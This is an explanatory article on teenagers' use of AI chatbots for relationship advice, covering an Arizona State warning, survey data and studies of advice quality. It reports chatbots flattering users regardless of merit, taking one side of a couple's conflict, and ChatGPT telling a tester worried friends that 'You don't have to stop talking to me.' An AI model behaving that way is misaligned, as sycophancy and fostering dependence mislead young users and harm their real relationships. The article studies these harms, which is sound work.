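# Teenagers' use of AI chatbots for relationship advice, and the warning that it could hinder how they learn to relate to people

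## What did the researchers warn of in June 2026?

In June 2026 a group at Arizona State University argued in a medical journal that adolescents have to learn how relationships work by having them, and that advice from AI chatbots could get in the way. Teenagers use chatbots for homework, and many also ask them about friends who have stopped replying, fights with parents and people they have a crush on.

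The article, titled "How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health" according to the education news site EducationHQ, appeared in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. The lead author is Thao Ha, an associate professor of psychology whose laboratory studies teenage romance. Arizona State University's 29 June announcement, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, lists her co-authors as the doctoral student Jennifer Figueroa, the postdoctoral researcher Taren McGray, and Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, two high school students from Tucson, aged 16 and 17, who sit on a youth advisory board.

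Ha and McGray came to the subject from research on harm between young couples. In 2025 they published a call to action in the same journal about digital intimate partner violence, meaning harassment, monitoring and coercion by phone and app. In an interview about it, Arizona State University's *ASU professor confronts a hidden global crisis* (2025), Ha said that teenagers were beginning to form emotional and even romantic connections with AI systems, and that this made the need for clear protections more urgent. This background helps explain why the warning about chatbot advice also mentions dating violence.

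### Advice, companionship and flattery

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose products, so the same program can explain a chemistry problem and interpret an ambiguous text message. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs as a friend, confidant or partner, or that somebody uses as one. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* gives Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples of products designed for companionship. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026), a republication of the university's announcement with added notes, defines companionship by use instead, so ChatGPT also counts when a person turns to it for emotional support. The choice of definition affects any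 statistic on companion use, because a girl who asks ChatGPT how to apologize to her sister could count as a companion user under Disabled World's definition but not under Drexel's.

A teenager who asks a general chatbot for advice about someone, such as a sister, still has to deal with that person afterwards. With a companion chatbot, the relationship is with the chatbot itself, and the user comes back for its company. In practice the two uses overlap, partly because a chatbot can do the same task in a more or less friendly manner. For an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15, Kim (2025) prepared two matched transcripts in which a chatbot responded to the same everyday social problem. Both offered some emotional support, but in one the chatbot sounded like a friend, using the first person and the language of affection and commitment, while in the other it stated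 plainly that it was not human and kept to an informational tone.

The Arizona State researchers do not separate using a chatbot as a companion from asking one for occasional advice. The university lists the tools they have in mind as ChatGPT, Replika, Claude and Character.AI. This makes the warning broad but also harder to test, since a finding about people who spend their evenings with a Replika partner may not hold for people who ask a general chatbot one question after a bad day.

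Much of the argument depends on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not that is warranted. Two researchers gave examples in the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), a panel discussion in which Ha also took part. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, remarked that, according to chatbots, he has an endless supply of great ideas. Alison Lee, who studies how AI affects human connection, described a teenager who has fought with his father, has said some mean things himself, and asks the chatbot whether he was in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot tells him he was totally in the right. That answer may be correct, but he would have received it even if he had been in the wrong, so it doesn't help him judge how he behaved.

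### Two risks

The researchers start from the premise that adolescents learn to calm themselves, resolve conflicts, see another person's side and set boundaries mostly through emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family. They call this relational learning. Ha, who has spent years filming teenage couples as they talk about jealousy, described the process to the panel as a long series of tiny responses. One partner makes a demand, the other gives in or objects, and over time each builds up a "menu" of ways to respond that they carry into adult life.

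The researchers call their first risk *relational displacement*, in which a teenager talks to AI instead of people. They reason that when a teenager takes a problem with a friend, parent or partner to a chatbot because it is easier, the difficult conversation with that person never happens, and the teenager loses a chance to practice. By this reasoning, teenagers who do this often enough end up with weaker relationship skills. Because such skills help protect people against depression, anxiety and loneliness, their mental health may eventually suffer.

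The teenagers who met with the researchers said that some of their peers go to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, while others ask AI for help with homework when they could have messaged a classmate. The homework example doesn't involve relationship advice, but it removes a small, ordinary reason to contact someone. If the researchers are right that friendships rest partly on such contacts, a chatbot could displace relational learning even when teenagers don't use it to talk about feelings.

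The warning is about using a chatbot as a "substitute" for talking to people. A boy who asks a chatbot how to begin a hard conversation with his girlfriend, and then has the conversation, has lost no practice and may have gained some courage. His question counts as displacement only if he never goes on to talk to her.

The other risk, *maladaptive relational learning*, concerns what teenagers learn from the chatbot itself, which answers at once and consistently validates them. The researchers think this may reinforce unhealthy, fixed ideas that a teenager already holds about relationships. It may also lead the teenager to expect the same speed and approval from friends and partners, who get tired and disagree. Over time, the researchers say, the result could be unhealthy patterns in relationships and greater vulnerability to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. Ortega, the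 student co-author, said that the chatbot is "programmed to like you" and that a person who is fully satisfied in everything never learns from an obstacle.

At the panel, three months before the university's announcement, Ha described how a chatbot's validation could lead to violence. In this hypothetical case, a teenager who is slightly coercive, or who wants somewhat more control over what a partner does, describes the situation to a chatbot. The chatbot backs him up, and he presses harder. Ha called this a classic coercive cycle, the kind that leads to partner violence both online and in person, with a language model now reinforcing the behavior. The scenario depends on the chatbot siding with the controlling partner.

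The two risks would call for different remedies. An honest chatbot that told the boy he was being controlling would largely deal with maladaptive learning. It would not reduce displacement, and might increase it, since better advice gives teenagers more reason to skip talking to a person. The quarrel with a partner involves both risks, because the teenager avoids the partner and gets the chatbot's approval at the same time.

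### What the authors grant, and what they ask for

Ha and her co-authors do not want teenagers to avoid AI. They acknowledge that it offers immediate guidance without judgment and may be most useful to those who face barriers to ordinary support: teenagers who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or have little access to counseling. One teenager told the researchers that AI is "cheaper than a therapist" and makes information available to people who might never seek help. Privacy also appeals to teenagers. Young people Lee interviewed in December 2024 said they turned to AI because it did not judge them and talking to it had no repercussions.

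These concessions weaken the displacement argument more than they might seem to. A teenager with nobody safe to tell would never have had the conversation that the chatbot supposedly replaces. Ha came close to saying this at the panel, where she said that AI can be "a lifesaver" for some young people and that public schools in Arizona do little for social and emotional development. She also worried that teenagers who feel unseen might quickly become dependent. Some experiments with adults have found short-term relief from loneliness, but she compared this to a Band-Aid whose longer-term consequences nobody has followed.

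*Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), which lists potential benefits alongside potential harms, also suggests that AI could take over tedious work and free adolescents for more important learning, including social learning. This would work against displacement. On that view, using a chatbot for homework frees an hour that a teenager can spend with friends. Whether teenagers do spend it that way is an empirical question, and the displacement account of the homework example predicts the opposite.

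The researchers want more studies of how interacting with AI affects adolescents over time. They ask schools, communities and policymakers to fund relationship education and counseling, and to give young people chances to talk openly about relationships. The teenagers dismissed age verification as ineffective. The researchers also think a chatbot designed with adolescent development in mind could support self-reflection and then direct the user back toward people. Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old whose interview accompanied the panel, has tried to build something like this. When a user wants to ask a girl out, her advice app, AskElle, offers practice at being rejected so that he feels able to ask her in person.

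### An argument, and how the headlines treated it

Nothing in the university's announcement indicates that the researchers measured any effect of chatbots on teenagers. It gives no sample size, no comparison between teenagers who use chatbots and those who do not, and no test of relationship skills. The researchers draw on developmental psychology, on surveys by the Pew Research Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology that show how common chatbot use is, and on what high school students told them. Disabled World's editor calls the article a "peer-reviewed commentary", which fits this material. It also fits the pair's record with The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, whose podcast page for *Thao Ha on adolescent digital intimate partner violence* labels an earlier piece by Ha and McGray a "Comment". Peer review of a commentary means that other specialists have looked over the argument,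 but it does not supply missing data.

The students' testimony deserves some weight because they know what their friends do with chatbots, which most psychologists do not. Ortega said she had not expected so many teenagers to share her concerns. But the announcement does not say how many students the researchers met or how they found them, and young people who agree to advise a laboratory on technology and relationships may well worry about the subject more than their classmates do. Their examples show that some teenagers seek validation from chatbots after a quarrel, but not that this made them worse at handling quarrels.

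There are decent reasons to publish an argument before there is much evidence for it. Allen told the panel that a traditional research project takes six or seven years from idea to outcome, while chatbots change from month to month. There was also little research to cite. Hopelab's *we still have time* reports a review by a University of North Carolina team, which found the research on adolescents and AI to be "in its earliest stages". Most of it dealt with education. Less than 15% addressed mental health, and even fewer studies looked at companionship or social development.

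The headlines were more certain than the article, whose title includes the word "may". The university's headline uses "poses risks" and "study shows", although the text beneath it is full of "may" and "could". "Companionship" in that headline is also a stretch, since one of the examples is homework help. Beech's *Study warns chatbots pose mental health risk to teens*, written for the agency Talker News, opens by stating flatly that chatbots pose a risk to teenagers' mental health. In the article, mental health is the last step in the reasoning, after several others that each need their own evidence. Beech also left out the list of teenagers who stand to benefit most.

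The Spanish translation made the warning sound even firmer. According to Europa Press' *Los adolescentes ya usan la IA para pedir consejos sobre amor* (2026), the researchers "have observed" that the technology may alter how young people learn to relate, and they "detected" two major risks, where the university had written that they "highlighted" them. By September, Tucson's newspaper, the Arizona Daily Star, had published Blaser's *Teens turn to AI chatbots for advice, experts warn of risks* (2026), with a summary that lists relational displacement and inaccurate feedback as dangers of asking chatbots for mental health advice. Bad advice is a real but separate concern, because displacement could happen even if every answer were excellent.

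### The study of 300 couples

Ha is leading a study that could supply some of the missing measurements. The National Institute of Mental Health is funding it, and the team was still recruiting when the university made its announcement. The team plans to follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months, using data from their phones to find out when and in which contexts digital interactions help or harm their relationships, mental health and schoolwork. @HEART Lab's *Our Studies* calls the study CIELO and lists co-investigators at Arizona State, Ohio State, Harvard and the University of California, Irvine. The award is $3.6 million, according to Ohio State University's *Brinberg co-investigator on $3.6M NIH grant* (2024).

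However, the team designed the study to examine digital dating abuse, in which partners use technology to threaten, monitor or coerce each other. According to the grant's public abstract on NIH RePORTER, *Bidirectional effects between adolescent digital dating abuse dynamics and mental health*, the researchers aim to learn whether mental health problems lead to such abuse, whether supportive parents and friends protect against it, and how abuse and mental health affect each other in the long run. None of these aims concerns chatbots. The 600 teenagers will fill in daily reports and upload screenshots of exchanges with their partners. The researchers will code the screenshots for abuse, and software will estimate the teenagers' mood from the text they type on their phones.

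Some of that could still bear on the warning. If the researchers can tell when a teenager is typing to a chatbot, they could check whether those who consult one after a quarrel say less to their partner the next day. The abstract does not say that they will be able to tell. The study is also observational, so it can show which came first, but something else, such as a bad month, might explain both the chatbot use and the silence. Every participant will have a partner at the start, so the study leaves out teenagers who talk to a chatbot and never start a relationship, the group displacement would have affected most. A couple who joined in June 2026 would finish in December 2027.

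## How many teenagers ask chatbots about relationships, and what do they ask?

Most American teenagers use chatbots, but only a minority appear to ask them for help with friends, family or partners, and those who do seem to ask only occasionally. The published percentages range from 12% to 72%, which makes this hard to see. Most come from questions about something broader than relationship advice, such as advice on any subject, or something different, such as companionship.

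### What the surveys counted

The most reliable American figures come from the Pew Research Center, whose data the Arizona State researchers cite. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. 57% had ever used one to find information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. These percentages include teenagers who never use chatbots. Among users alone, about 19% had used one for emotional support or advice.

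The sample is good. Pew's contractor, Ipsos, recruits its panel by post from a list of nearly all American addresses, and it invited 3,516 parents at random for this survey, according to the Pew Research Center, so people could not sign up just because AI interested them. The question's wording is weaker. "Emotional support or advice" covers a boy who is anxious about exams, which has nothing to do with relationships. It may miss a girl who asks how to word a text to a friend, if she considers that practical advice. Some teenagers may also have held back because Ipsos reached them through their parents. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, so some parents evidently did not know that their teenager used them.

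A similar share of young people ask chatbots about mental health. Researchers reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who used chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Some of that advice might be about relationships, such as a fight with a parent, but some might be about other problems, such as insomnia.

Most young people say they have asked AI for advice of some kind. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, got a similar result from a survey of 3,466 American teenagers,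 in which about 66% of chatbot users had sought advice. The 68% and 66% figures cover advice on any subject, such as which laptop to buy, and not just relationships.

Gallup's percentages also need care. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. In the other two, it interviewed random samples face to face. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work. Habits also differ greatly between countries. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. The international 68% may therefore be too high for American teenagers. Having an AI companion also doesn't always mean having a close bond with it. Almost half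 of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common.

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. In its 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once. The survey counted general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions, according to *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026). Michael Robb, who presented the results, said the main reasons for using companions were entertainment and curiosity. He put the share who used them for social interaction and relationships at 33%, which combines practicing conversation, emotional support, role-play, friendship and flirting. This figure is separate from Gallup's 33%.

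Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports from the same survey that about a third of companion users had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Since 72% of teenagers had used companions, that is about 24% of all teenagers. This finding comes closer to the Arizona State researchers' concern, but the serious matter need not have been a relationship, and doing this once was enough to count. In 2026 the organization asked a younger group, aged 9 to 17, about AI use more broadly and found that 86% had used some form of AI. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) also attributes the 72% to this later survey, but it comes from the earlier one.

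The Arizona State researchers also cite figures from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington. 42% of high school students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for friendship, and 19% said so for a romantic relationship with AI. These figures show that many students have come across such uses, but not how many have tried them. If one girl in a class of 30 has a chatbot boyfriend and tells everybody, all 30 can truthfully say yes. Neither figure measures how many teenagers ask for advice, and much of the warning concerns those who ask an AI about a human partner.

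The Digital Wellness Lab asked about relationship advice directly in a survey before the one with Gallup. In November and December 2025, it questioned about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, all of whom had used a chatbot (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*). Among those who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, 27% in the United States and Brazil and 12% in France said they asked about relationships "often" or "almost always". For the Americans, relationships were about as common a subject as health, and slightly less common than college plans or daily routines.

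That 27% is a share of the teenagers who ask chatbots for advice, who are only some of the users, so it doesn't apply to all American teenagers. It also excludes anyone who asks about a friend only once or twice a year. Most of the advice-seekers had not relied on the chatbot alone. In the United States, 72% had also discussed the same topic with a parent and 68% with a friend. American boys asked for personal advice more often than girls on every topic, and 40% of boys frequently used chatbots to role-play social situations, compared with 23% of girls.

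### How one teenager can fit four figures

The figures of 12%, 33%, 68% and 72% can all be true because different people were answering different questions.

| Share | Source | Who answered | What a "yes" means | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17, including those who do not use chatbots | Has ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | Autumn 2025 |
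| 33% | Gault, on Gallup's survey | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Has used AI as a companion | Summer 2026 |
| 68% | Gault, on Gallup's survey | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Has asked AI for advice, on any subject | Summer 2026 |
| 72% | Common Sense Media | American teenagers | Has used an AI companion at least once | Spring 2025 |

Suppose a 16-year-old American girl once spent an evening talking to a pirate character on Character.AI because her friends were doing it. Since then she has asked ChatGPT which science course to take and, once, how to turn down a friend's invitation without hurting her feelings. If she had answered all of these surveys, she would have counted toward the 72% because of the pirate and toward the 68% because of the science course. She might well have told Pew that she had never used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, because she saw the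 invitation as a question about wording. She would have told Gallup that she had no AI companion.

All four answers would be honest, but they would be the same if she had never asked about her friend, which is the only thing she did that matters to the Arizona State warning.

### What teenagers typed

Surveys also depend on what teenagers remember and are willing to admit. Maheux and her colleagues, at the University of North Carolina and the online safety company Aura, looked instead at what young people typed. Parents had installed Aura's monitoring app on their children's phones and tablets, and an optional keyboard recorded the text. The study covers 3,363 American users, most aged 10 to 17, and 88 AI apps, from January to September 2025. The researchers divided the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. After checking a language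 model's judgments against records they had coded by hand, they used it to sort the user-app-days by theme.

The theme closest to relationship advice is "social practice", which means rehearsing a real interaction with someone or asking for help with it. The researchers made up their examples to protect privacy. In one, a child wants to practice telling their parents about a grade. They found social practice among 518 users, or 15%, but on only 3% of user-app-days, an average of 2.4 days per person over nine months. Users also sought emotional support only occasionally. About 12% sought help with sadness, worry or loneliness, on an average of three days each, and 8% vented anger or frustration, on an average of a little over two days each.

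Around 15% of users took part in romantic role-play and 16% in sexual role-play, about the same share as for social practice, but they did so on more days, averaging seven and twelve respectively. A few heavy users raise these averages, since half of all the young people in the study used AI apps on four days or fewer. Relational displacement is supposed to harm teenagers who turn to chatbots often, but most of those who asked for help with a real relationship did not do so often. The repeated use was in role-play, which fits better with the researchers' other concern, that teenagers learn what to expect of people from the chatbot. Romantic and sexual role-play also took up a larger share of days among the youngest users than among those aged 16 and 17.

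The keyboard could have missed a good deal of relationship advice. It recorded nothing typed on a laptop, and the researchers left out chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat's. Children could switch the keyboard off, and a teenager whose parents pay for monitoring software has a reason to ask private questions elsewhere. Some requests for advice, such as a girl asking what it means when a boy stops replying, may have been coded as "tool use", the category for ordinary questions, which accounted for 62% of user-app-days. The researchers also did not count role-play as social practice, although they accept that it may serve the same psychological purpose.

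What teenagers typed agrees fairly well with what they told Pew. Pew's 16% for casual conversation is equivalent to 25% of chatbot users, and Maheux and her colleagues also found friendly conversation among 25% of their users. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is about 19% of users, and the keyboard data put it between 12% and 21%, depending on how many people sought both kinds of emotional support. The ages and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that teenagers are hiding a great deal of emotional use from Pew.

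The surveys are less informative about role-play, because teenagers who regularly role-played a romance with a fictional character could truthfully have told Pew that they used chatbots "for fun or entertainment".

### Feelings, conflicts and other people's signals

The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that works on AI and human connection, sorted about 1,500 answers from young people and found that their questions were mainly about processing emotions, navigating conflict and reading other people's signals. The Californian television station KEYT reported that, in what appears to be the same research, 18% of respondents used AI for personal and relational support, including relationship advice.

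Teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab survey gave examples of the first two. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy said he asked AI about his feelings because his parents worked a lot and he had no friends. A 14-year-old in France asked what to do after a disagreement with a friend, and the chatbot told him to just talk to the friend. Reading signals would include asking whether a one-word reply means a friend is angry.

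The three kinds of question differ in the risk that a chatbot will replace talking to the other person. A teenager who works out with a chatbot why she feels hurt may be better prepared to talk to the person who hurt her. With questions about conflict, the chatbot could most easily replace a conversation that needs to happen, though it advised the French boy to have one. With questions about signals, only the friend who sent the one-word reply knows what it meant. The chatbot has to guess from one side of the story, and a teenager who accepts the guess may never ask the friend.

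Some teenagers ask chatbots for more than advice. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl told the Digital Wellness Lab that she was too much in love with a boy to talk to him properly, so she had ChatGPT write her replies to his messages. She still talked to him, so a study that only counted conversations would not show that the chatbot had displaced any. But by the Arizona State researchers' reasoning, she needed to practice writing those replies herself.

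Zhu analyzed 11,083 posts about AI written between January 2023 and July 2026 on r/teenagers, a Reddit forum. The largest group, 37%, was about everyday and social use, but it includes editing, calculations and jokes as well as advice, so it doesn't show how often teenagers ask about relationships. The share of posts about AI companionship fell over the period. One poster followed a chatbot's advice during an awkward moment on a date, then came back to warn the others not to trust it.

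## How good is the advice that chatbots give?

In a randomized experiment, 404 teenagers rated advice from language models somewhat higher than advice from parents. The experiment measured what they thought of the advice, but not what happened when anyone followed it. One Reddit user's disappointment is weak evidence that chatbots give bad dating advice.

### Parents against chatbots

*An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports a preregistered experiment with participants aged 13 to 17. Each read three realistic dating conflicts, taken from a popular relationship advice app, along with advice on how to respond. The advice came from a parent, a general chatbot (ChatGPT or Gemini) or AskElle, Elle Liemandt's dating advice app. AskElle runs on a fine-tuned model, which is an existing language model that its developer trained further for a narrower job.

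The researchers randomly assigned sources to conflicts and balanced the combinations so that no source got more than its share of easy cases. Each teenager rated several pieces of advice, so the researchers could compare ratings given by the same person, which is called a within-subject design. A teenager who rates everything highly does so for parents and chatbots alike, so this habit does not distort the comparison. The drawback is that the first reply a teenager reads may change how they judge the next one.

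The teenagers rated how much each reply would help them cope, how likely they were to act on it and how much they trusted it. Across these ratings, the models scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen reply from a model would score higher than a randomly chosen reply from a parent about 58% of the time. The researchers put the probability that the models had any advantage at more than 99%, but the advantage was modest and many parents did better than the chatbots.

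On average across the three conflicts, AskElle did no better than ChatGPT and Gemini. But while teenagers preferred the general chatbots when those gave the first advice they saw, they strongly preferred AskElle when it came third. Once they could compare all three sources, they overwhelmingly favored AskElle.

The researchers infer from this that generic advice will probably become less effective as teenagers consult an AI tool repeatedly. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the participants saw several sources one after another, whereas a teenager who only uses ChatGPT has nothing to compare it with. Most teenagers also don't ask often, so their first impression may matter most, and the participants' first impressions favored the general chatbots.

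### What the best answers had in common

The researchers also analyzed the wording of the advice to see what worked. Parents tended to diminish teenagers' feelings and dismiss the problem as temporary and superficial. The general chatbots were too accommodating, and sometimes reinforced a teenager's more extreme interpretation of events, which could encourage the teenager to keep going over the same worry. The most successful answers accepted the teenager's feelings while challenging their interpretation of what had happened. They led the teenager to a more hopeful view and gave clear steps to take, with examples of what to say.

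An invented case illustrates the difference. A 15-year-old boy finds out from a photo that his girlfriend went to a party on Friday without telling him. He concludes that she doesn't care about him and asks whether he should break up with her.

A parent using the dismissive style might tell him that he is fifteen, will have forgotten her by next summer and has exams to think about. A general chatbot might reply that his hurt is completely valid, that he deserves someone who includes him and that her behavior shows a lack of respect. An answer in the most successful style might first agree that a photo is a rotten way to find out. It would then point out that the photo shows she went to a party but not why she didn't mention it, and suggest that he ask her at school on Monday: "I felt left out when I saw the picture. What happened?"

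The parent may well be right about next summer, but that doesn't help the boy on Monday. The general chatbot treats his guess about her motives as fact, and he could easily end the relationship because of it. Only the last answer suggests he talk to the one person who knows what happened.

Other comparisons support the finding about affirmation. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes work by Cheng and colleagues, who compared advice from several language models with advice from ordinary people recruited online and found the models more sycophantic. In the dating study, however, teenagers gave their best ratings to answers that disagreed with them, as long as those answers took their feelings seriously first. This suggests that teenagers don't simply reward flattery, and that a more honest chatbot wouldn't necessarily drive them away.

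### AskElle and its founder's plans

Liemandt said in the Center for the Developing Adolescent interview that she became known on TikTok for dating advice. She had never dated at the time and made her videos by summarizing psychology articles. Hundreds of teenagers a day were sending her questions, so she built an app to answer them. Users talk to an avatar that looks like her. She said that the app uses the same underlying model as mainstream chatbots, but that she has tuned and instructed it to always encourage meeting in person.

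She said the app first asks a boy who is afraid to invite a girl to a school dance why he is scared. Is it because he really likes her, or because of what his friends will say if she turns him down? He then practices with the avatar, first holding a conversation, then listening, then building on what the other person says, and finally reading facial expressions. She said he should eventually feel confident enough to do without the app, and that if a user describes a toxic relationship, the app tells them to talk to a trusted adult.

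Liemandt said that AskElle never tells a teenager what to say, but the app's promotional text on Austin Startups advertises "tactical advice on crafting messages" and an extension for Apple's iMessage that guides users during actual conversations. A teenager who uses the extension this way is doing much the same as the Brazilian girl who had ChatGPT write her replies. The App Store listing, Ask Elle's *AskElle AI*, invited users to find out anonymously whether a crush liked them back and to compete on a leaderboard for matchmaking. In January 2025 it also carried an age rating of 17+, which would exclude most of the age range in the experiment.

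Liemandt's evidence that the app gets people to meet consists of messages from users, such as one who had asked a crush to prom. She acknowledged some selection bias, since people who write to the founder are likely to be the ones the app helped.

She also has a commercial interest in favorable research. Her project page at Alpha High School, where she was a student, sets out a plan to validate the app with "expert-backed research" and then expand through large-scale marketing. It quotes her ambition of reaching millions of students and "generating 1 billion dollars". In the interview, she named as a mentor the psychologist David Yeager, whose work on adolescents and social status shaped the app. The abstract of the dating study does not indicate whether either of them took part in the research, or whether any of the researchers had a stake in AskElle. A connection would be a reason to want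 another team to repeat the comparison, though it would not make the result wrong, and preregistration limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis afterwards.

The researchers took the conflicts from a popular relationship advice app, which they do not name in the abstract. If that app was AskElle, the tuned model was answering the kind of question its developer had built it for. That could explain some of its lead over ChatGPT and Gemini, but not why those two also beat the parents.

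### A good rating and a better relationship

The experiment used other people's conflicts, and strangers read the parents' advice on a screen. So parents could not draw on what they might know about their own child, such as that he always expects the worst or had the same quarrel with his last girlfriend, or ask him what he left out. The comparison also did not include friends, although the researchers note that adolescents turn to friends for help with romantic problems slightly more often than to parents (74% against 69%). A chatbot could therefore give better advice than parents but worse advice than a sensible best friend.

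The researchers also did not check whether teenagers used the advice or whether it helped. A teenager who said she would probably use it might not have dared to, or might have used it and made the quarrel worse. To find out, researchers would have to give teenagers advice on their own problems and ask both people in the relationship some weeks later how things had turned out.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) offers partial evidence on the quality of chatbot advice. It reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain, not teenagers in particular. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later said they had followed its advice. An automated check of the transcripts found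 that the advice rarely broke safety guidelines, but the advice had not improved participants' well-being when the researchers asked again two to three weeks later.

Well-being is a broad measure, and a person can reconcile with a sister without feeling happier about life in general. Still, the participants acted on the advice, and the researchers found no lasting benefit to them. High ratings for trust and likely use, such as those in the dating study, are therefore fairly weak evidence that advice helps.

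### What relationship professionals think

People were rating chatbots above human advisers well before the current models. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns. Each of the 404 participants compared one of its answers with the columnist's, and on the whole they found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic. Columnists write to entertain other readers as well as to help the person who asked, so the comparison may not have been entirely fair.

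Studies of relationship support have produced similar results. According to a review by Sharma, Vohra and Vowels (2026), in *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, users have rated AI responses as more empathetic and helpful than those of human relationship experts. Qualified relationship therapists have also given single chatbot sessions high marks for empathy, listening and exploration of the problem. The reviewers did not formally grade the quality of the studies they included. They doubt that a chatbot can offer the experience of falling out and making up that comes with a longer relationship with a person.

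Laura Vowels, one of the reviewers, has tested such a chatbot herself. She and her colleagues recruited 258 people who had an unresolved, non-abusive conflict with their partner, according to Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025). Some had one session with Amanda, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to act as an empathetic relationship therapist. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports that these users rated its therapeutic skills at 3.99 out of 5, but found its replies somewhat generic and repetitive, and only moderately good at offering a new perspective. That is a weakness when the person seeking advice is stuck in a quarrel.

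Therapists were more critical in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, published in May 2025. They thought the chatbots gave too much advice, and that it was generic, too directive and too strongly worded. Some of this criticism reflects the customs of therapy, where practitioners usually avoid telling clients what to do, whereas a teenager who asks how to answer a text message wants a suggestion.

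The therapists' objection to one reply from a chatbot called Pi is harder to dismiss. After a client described a conflict with his girlfriend, Pi said it was unfortunate that she had "reacted with anger and threats" and told him he deserved someone who respected him. The therapists thought this could make him angrier at her. One called it unfair to the girlfriend, since Pi had only his side of the story. The dating study found the same fault in ChatGPT and Gemini, and the therapists recognized it without teenagers' ratings to guide them.

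### Testers posing as teenagers

Experts have also tested chatbots using accounts that appear to belong to teenagers. These tests show what a chatbot would tell a 13-year-old, but because the testers write the questions, the tests cannot show how a real 13-year-old would react to the answers.

In January and February 2026, reviewers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 using accounts for imaginary users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so the reviewers gave false ages to open the accounts. Anthropic has since released successors to all three models. Claude consistently directed the testers toward friends, parents and counselors, but its advice on relationships and other personal problems was uneven. Some answers were too definitive, and others were too generic to address what the teenager was dealing with.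 The reviewers attribute both faults to Claude lacking the knowledge that a friend or parent would have of the person asking.

Judging a chatbot by a single reply may also make it look better than it is. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that specialists from Stanford and Common Sense Media spent four months testing ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The chatbots handled short, scripted questions well but did worse in long conversations. Although that research dealt with mental health rather than dating, it is a reason for caution about the experiment with parents, in which teenagers rated written advice and could not reply to it.

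The most recent test covers the chatbot that young Americans mention most. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half of them before the launch. The organization rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, largely because of how it handled crises, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. It was much less critical of the ordinary relationship advice, and found the answers on friendships, family conflict and coming out "generally age-appropriate". Because the organization judged the product so harshly overall, this is fairly good evidence that the everyday advice is not alarming, though age-appropriate advice isn't necessarily useful.

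When testers described a threat from another person, such as an aggressive brother or harassment at a party, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. In one test, a tester posing as a teenager wrote that friends had complained about how much time the teenager spent talking to ChatGPT. It acknowledged the friends' concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Common Sense Media received the same sentence in tests before and after the launch. A good adviser would probably have suggested asking those friends what they had noticed.

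## What do teenagers learn by handling relationships themselves?

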